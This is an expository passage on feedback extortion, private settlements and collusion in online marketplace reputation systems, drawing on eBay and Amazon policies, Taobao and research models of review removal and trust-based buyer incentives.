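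eBay's 2008 rule removed this weapon from sellers but left buyers with theirs. According to ChannelX, an e-commerce news site, eBay acknowledged at the time that sellers feared "feedback extortion". In Britain it made buyers wait seven days before leaving a bad rating for established high-volume sellers, and cut the time for leaving feedback from 90 days to 60.

### Feedback extortion

eBay defines feedback extortion as threatening a seller with negative feedback to get something that was not part of the original listing. In the example in its *Feedback policy*, a buyer pays for a camera, then threatens to leave a negative rating unless the seller adds a better memory card and a case for free.

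Whether a buyer's threat is extortion depends on whether its demand is justified. A buyer that receives an address list full of errors and says "refund me or I will tell everyone" is applying the pressure that makes reputation work. The same threat is extortion if the list is good. The seller usually knows which case it is in, but other agents in the market can't tell from the message alone.

A buyer who threatens a bad rating can demand up to the amount that rating would cost the seller, which may have nothing to do with the price of the goods. At the rates that Cabral and Hortaçsu measured on eBay, a first negative rating would cost a seller with 100 sales a week about $500 in a month. A buyer of a $10 item could demand $200 from that seller, who would save money by paying. A software buyer could try this on every seller in a market for little more than the price of the purchases.

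eBay removes all extorted feedback for which it has evidence. eBay's *Abusive buyer policy* tells sellers that they need not agree to extras, and that a seller who delivers what the listing promised, or cancels the sale, is safe from negative feedback. Buyers who break the policy risk warnings, the loss of refund rights and suspension. eBay may take no action if it is unsure what happened. The policy also forbids buyers to request a partial refund without returning the item. That works for cameras, but the buyer of an address list can return it and keep a copy.

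Amazon's approach puts more of the burden on the seller. According to a March 2026 post by an Amazon community account, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), sellers may not offer a refund or anything else in exchange for removing feedback, even if the buyer first threatened to leave a bad rating. Amazon may suspend sellers who do. The post told sellers to answer politely, resolve any genuine complaint, report the threat and keep records. If the buyer posts the bad rating anyway, the seller can reply in public and ask Amazon to remove it, but Amazon may decline.

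Sellers disagreed about this advice. One said that reporting buyers achieves nothing, and that resolving an extortionist's complaint amounts to paying the ransom. Another said they had reported the message with the button beneath it, told the buyer so, and never heard from the buyer again. In *Buyer Scam Alert*, an undated post, the Amazon moderator SEAmod had warned of a rise in buyers who lose a refund claim and then demand the money directly from the seller under threat of bad feedback. One seller doubted that many people pay. These accounts show that extortion happens, but not how often.

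A buyer's threat to leave negative feedback has force on Amazon partly because, according to PPC Land, sellers risk losing the right to sell if more than 1 per cent of their orders end in negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a disputed card payment. One bad rating is enough to put a seller with 60 orders over that limit, at 1.7 per cent, whereas a seller with 6,000 orders can receive 60 without exceeding it. On eBay, negative feedback does not affect the site's own assessment of a seller's performance, so the threat works only by changing what buyers think of the seller.

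Amazon also made low ratings easier to leave. In July 2025 it announced that buyers could rate sellers with stars alone, a change that took effect on 4 August (News_Amazon, 2025, *Update to seller feedback experience*). Under the first version of the announcement, sellers could not use the normal appeal for a rating without text, though they could still report a violation. Under the version updated on 31 July, buyers would have to choose a reason for any rating below four stars, and Amazon would check it. In Amazon's tests, many star-only ratings came from satisfied customers who had not previously written anything, so average scores may rise.

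Sellers objected that they could not tell whether a star-only rating was a mistake or an attack. One suggested allowing star-only ratings for praise but requiring an explanation for criticism. Amazon had tried star-only ratings in 2023 and dropped them after similar protests, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon Brings Back Star Only Ratings*. A one-star rating with no comment contains no evidence of an extortionist's threat, and if the buyer also makes the demand outside Amazon's message system, the seller has little proof. In *Buyer leaes negative feedback becuse FBA delviered the order after 6 days*, Seller_IVzVE2KR0Y7xE described a buyer who demanded a refund by phone and text, and said that Amazon had taken no action.

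Even a documented threat may not get a rating removed. In a case raised by Seller_TNGt4Y2bie81C, an Amazon employee advised reporting the buyer's threatening message, but said the rating would stay because it was about a restocking fee, which buyers may criticise. Under eBay's written policy, a proven threat would be grounds for removal.

### Settlements that later buyers never hear about

Threats can also distort ratings when the buyer has a fair complaint. In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis point out that traders often use the threat of a negative review to reach a compromise. If they reach one, no review appears, so the platform has no sign that anything went wrong and shows the seller to new buyers as before.

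Refunding buyers in exchange for their silence can make cheating profitable again. If the $4 seller cheats everyone and refunds any buyer who threatens it, it earns $8 from each buyer who does not notice and loses the $2 it spent on careless work for each one it refunds. It earns more than an honest seller as long as fewer than 40 per cent of buyers threaten it, and its record stays spotless. If those buyers posted their complaints instead and everyone else left, a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 would be deterred once about 11 per cent of its victims complained. Each buyer who accepts a refund for staying silent benefits, but later buyers are worse off.

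Masterov and colleagues looked for signs of sales that had gone wrong in the messages buyers send to sellers after paying. They took a sample of American buyers from June 2011, with 773,283 purchases, and sorted the messages using a list of words such as "damaged" and "annoyed". About 85 per cent of purchases led to no message, and buyers reported a problem with 4 per cent of these, through a claim, a payment dispute or a poor rating. The figure was 13 per cent after a neutral message and over a third after a negative one. When the researchers also counted refunds, almost half of the sales with a negative message had gone wrong. Some of the extra cases were probably private settlements, though sellers also give refunds without any threat.

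Researchers scored each eBay seller by the share of its past sales that had led to a buyer message containing words from a list of negative terms. Buyers could not see this score. Buying from a seller whose score was one standard deviation worse than average raised the chance that the buyer made no purchase on eBay for the next year by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 8 per cent. Private complaints therefore contain information that public ratings miss. However, the list includes "negative feedback", so a buyer's message threatening to leave it would count against the seller being extorted. Sellers that knew about the score could also move awkward conversations elsewhere.

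Masterov and colleagues use a simpler signal, the number of positive ratings divided by all sales, so sales without a rating lower the seller's score. Suppose two sellers each have 100 sales and one negative rating, but one has 60 positive ratings and the other has 30. About 98 and 97 per cent of their ratings are positive, but their scores on this signal are 60 and 30 per cent.

eBay has since moved in the opposite direction. Since March 2026 it has automatically left positive feedback when a tracked order arrives on time, the buyer has reported no problem and the buyer has left no rating. This helps honest sellers whose satisfied customers never bother to rate them. One Amazon seller reported 2,500 reviews from 370,000 orders, and such a seller's record is much thinner than its sales would suggest. But if a cheated buyer settles by private message and eBay does not treat that as a reported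 problem, the sale may now go on record as a success.

### Letting sellers remove reviews themselves

The Chinese shopping site Taobao tried letting sellers delete reviews. At hearings it held in 2018, sellers complained that they often paid blackmailers because a false review would damage their sales while Taobao investigated. Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang, in *Decentralizing Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms*, cite a count of about 26,000 sellers in one product category whom buyers tried to blackmail during six months of 2012. In one court case, a buyer had extorted five times the price of a laptop.

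In one model, a seller's product is either good or bad, and customers do not know which. A malicious customer buys the product, posts a negative review and offers to remove it for a ransom. The most this customer can demand is the future profit that the seller would lose if the review stayed up. That loss depends on how far the review changes other customers' beliefs, which the model calculates with a formula. The table assumes that a good product satisfies nine in ten customers and a bad one satisfies none, that half of ordinary visitors buy, and that sellers leave blackmailers' reviews in place.

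| Share of visitors who are blackmailers | Belief that the product is good after one negative review, if it was 50% before | The same, if it was 95% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 66% |
| 5% | 16% | 78% |
| 30% | 34% | 91% |
| 70% | 46% | 94% |

Blackmail does the most harm when customers are unsure about quality. It also weakens honest complaints. If 70 per cent of visitors are blackmailers, a negative review hardly changes anyone's mind, so each blackmailer can demand less, but customers with real grievances also lose most of their power over the seller. Sellers in the model may raise their prices to deter blackmailers, who have to buy first. Ordinary customers then pay more, buy less and so write fewer reviews.

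Papanastasiou and colleagues compare two remedies. In the usual one, the seller reports the review and the platform decides whether to remove it. In the other, the seller deletes the review at once, and if the platform later judges the deletion unjustified, it restores the review and fines the seller. Suppose the false review would cost the $4 seller all its future custom, worth $36, and that the platform recognises 90 per cent of false reviews. Treating the $36 as fixed, which the full model does not, and reporting as free, the results depend on how often the platform decides in time:

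| Cases decided in time | Largest ransom if the platform removes reviews | Smallest fine that stops the seller deleting honest reviews | Largest ransom if the seller removes reviews, at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.84 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| 50% | $19.80 | $18.00 | $3.60 |
| 10% | $32.76 | $32.40 | $3.60 |

A blackmailer who has to spend $10 on the product would lose money on a $3.60 ransom. When the seller deletes reviews, a slow platform can make up for its delay with a larger fine, so only its accuracy matters. But too large a fine can make blackmail profitable again. In the middle row, a fine above about $82 would make sellers so afraid of a mistaken ruling that they would pay a ransom of more than $10.

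The usual remedy is to let sellers have false reviews removed, but a platform that is only moderately efficient at this can leave sellers worse off than no platform at all. Customers who know about the removals give more weight to the negative reviews that remain, so a false review that survives does more harm and its author can demand more from the seller.

In the model, the platform never mistakes an honest complaint for a false one. If it approved half of all unjustified deletions, the smallest effective fine in the middle row would rise from $18 to $54. A fine will not deter a seller that is about to leave the market or change its name unless the platform already holds its money. An honest warning helps nobody while it is missing from the site, even if the platform restores it later. Papanastasiou and colleagues support the proposal with calculations, not data from Taobao.

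In the ERC-8004 registries for software agents, only the client who gave a rating can revoke it, so a blackmailer can post a bad rating and demand payment to remove it. Banning revocation would prevent this, but blackmailers could still make threats before posting, and honest buyers could not correct their mistakes. Among commercial sites, eBay allows a seller to ask a buyer to change feedback, while Amazon's *Customer Product Review Policies* forbid sellers to ask a customer to update or remove a product review, even after solving the problem.

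### Rewarding buyers whose reports others trust

A buyer gains little by writing an honest report, so a market may have to pay for one. Some schemes pay buyers according to how well their ratings match those of others. These schemes need a central body to handle the money, and buyers can get paid for lying if they agree to give the same false ratings. Zhang, Cohen and Larson propose in *Leveraging a Social Network of Trust for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces* that sellers provide the reward instead, by making better offers to buyers whose opinions other buyers respect.

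Purchases in their market work like this:

- A buyer announces what it wants. A central server keeps a list of "neighbours" for each buyer, the other buyers whose past ratings have proved most reliable for it.
- The buyer consults its neighbours and admits only the most trusted sellers to an auction. It occasionally lets in a seller it knows nothing about.
- The sellers bid, knowing how respected the buyer is, and the buyer takes the best offer.
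- The buyer pays, sees what the winner delivers and rates it. Buyers who have this buyer as a neighbour will use the rating.

A buyer's reputation R is high if many buyers have it as a neighbour, especially if they trust it strongly and are themselves respected. If m sellers bid and S is the gap between the product's value and its cost, the seller expects that satisfying the buyer will bring a future profit of

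E = n · (S/m²) · ΔP · R

Here n is the number of purchases expected from buyers, S/m² is the average profit from taking part in one auction, and ΔP is the rise in the seller's chance of admission. A seller that ignored the future would bid its cost plus S/m. One that takes it into account lowers its bid by

D = (1/m) · [(m − 1)E + Eᵐ/(S + E)ᵐ⁻¹]

Suppose an address list is worth $11.50, costs $6 to make, and attracts five bidders, so S is $5.50. A seller bids $7.10 to a buyer whom nobody listens to. The seller bids $6.70 if satisfying the buyer would bring 50 cents of future profit, and $6.30 if it would bring a dollar. Competition makes sellers pass on about four-fifths of the gain to buyers.

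In the proof, the discount rises with R because E does, so a more respected buyer pays less over its lifetime and wants to be respected. The final step, that honest reporting is the way to earn respect, depends not on the equations but on the method of choosing neighbours, which favours buyers whose ratings agree with others', and on most of those others being honest. The exact discount formula also assumes that S is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. Without that assumption, Zhang and colleagues show more generally that bids fall as R rises. An earlier version of the work, *Theoretical Validation and Extended Experimental Support for a Trust-Based Incentive Mechanism* by Zhang, Larson and Cohen, stated that future gain grows with the number of a buyer's followers without deriving it. The later paper derives this, but assumes that the seller's chance of being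 admitted by other buyers rises in proportion to their trust in the first buyer.

To account for sellers' honesty, they rely on Kim's earlier result that admitting only trusted bidders keeps quality up, and they assume that a seller who cheats a buyer loses that buyer for good.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 90 buyers and nine sellers over 30 days, with some buyers leaving and others joining every day. After about ten days, buyers who never lied had the best reputations, followed by those who lied in 20 per cent of their ratings, then those who lied in 40 per cent. Honest buyers also made slightly more profit, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to the small number of purchases. Buyers who rated all their purchases did better than those who rated a third, so the scheme also rewards buyers for rating more of their purchases.

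Limiting the number of bidders was essential. In a market with 90 sellers, the sellers that lied most made the most money when 30 could bid in each auction. When only six could bid, honest sellers made the most. More bidders reduce the profit on honest sales, so buyers have less to take away from a seller that cheats. By the bidding formula, a seller of address lists has a margin of about 92 cents with six bidders and 18 cents with 30. If cheating gains $4, the discount factor needed for honesty is 0.81 with six bidders and 0.96 with 30.

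The rewards here do not depend on whether a rating is good or bad, unlike the incentives for praise that eBay bans. But a bad review from a respected buyer hurts a seller more, so that buyer could extort more by threatening to write one. A false rating would lower the buyer's standing, though perhaps not by enough to deter extortion, since lying in a fifth of ratings did the simulated buyers little harm.

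### What colluding buyers do to the scheme

Zhang and colleagues argue that honest buyers will keep colluders off their lists of neighbours, because the colluders' ratings will differ from their own. They assume that some honest buyers exist and leave an experimental test to future work.

Colluding buyers can exploit the way the scheme calculates reputation. Each buyer repeatedly passes its reputation on to its neighbours, in proportion to its trust in them, until the numbers settle. Suppose six dishonest buyers always give the same ratings, so that the server makes them one another's five neighbours, and one honest buyer outside the ring also has a member as a neighbour. If every buyer passes on its whole reputation, some flows into the ring at each step and none flows out. As long as the other buyers' chains of neighbours lead to that honest buyer, the ring ends up with all the reputation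 in the market, and sellers would then give its members their best prices. Search engines faced the same problem with web pages that linked only to one another. The usual fix is to give everyone a small fixed share of reputation at each step, which limits the damage but does not remove it.

The server assigns random neighbours to new buyers, so they can easily end up with a neighbour who belongs to a ring of colluding raters. New buyers are also the most likely to believe the ring when it praises a dishonest seller or slanders an honest one. Zhang and colleagues' earlier version reduces one kind of abuse by counting ratings within a time window, so that a liar cannot outweigh other buyers by posting many ratings.

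### Who bears the cost

Established sellers can survive many dishonest ratings, but honest newcomers often cannot. In Zhang and colleagues' market, newcomers also have trouble getting a first rating. If buyers admitted an unknown seller to 5 per cent of their auctions, and each auction had six equally matched sellers, the newcomer would win about one in every 120 auctions the buyers held. It would need around 720 auctions to collect the six good ratings that the new seller in the first example had.

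Small sellers are easier to extort wherever a rule counts bad ratings as a percentage of sales, because each bad rating raises their percentage more. Larger sellers also have staff to keep records and appeal unfair ratings. A small seller may therefore give in to demands that a large one would refuse.

Private gossip disadvantages agents outside the group that shares it. A buyer without connections misses the warnings and, under a scheme like Zhang and colleagues', pays more than a well-connected buyer for the same list. A seller outside the group has no friends there to vouch for it and may never learn what members say about it, which would leave it unable to answer their accusations. On a public site, it could post a reply, as eBay advises sellers to do.
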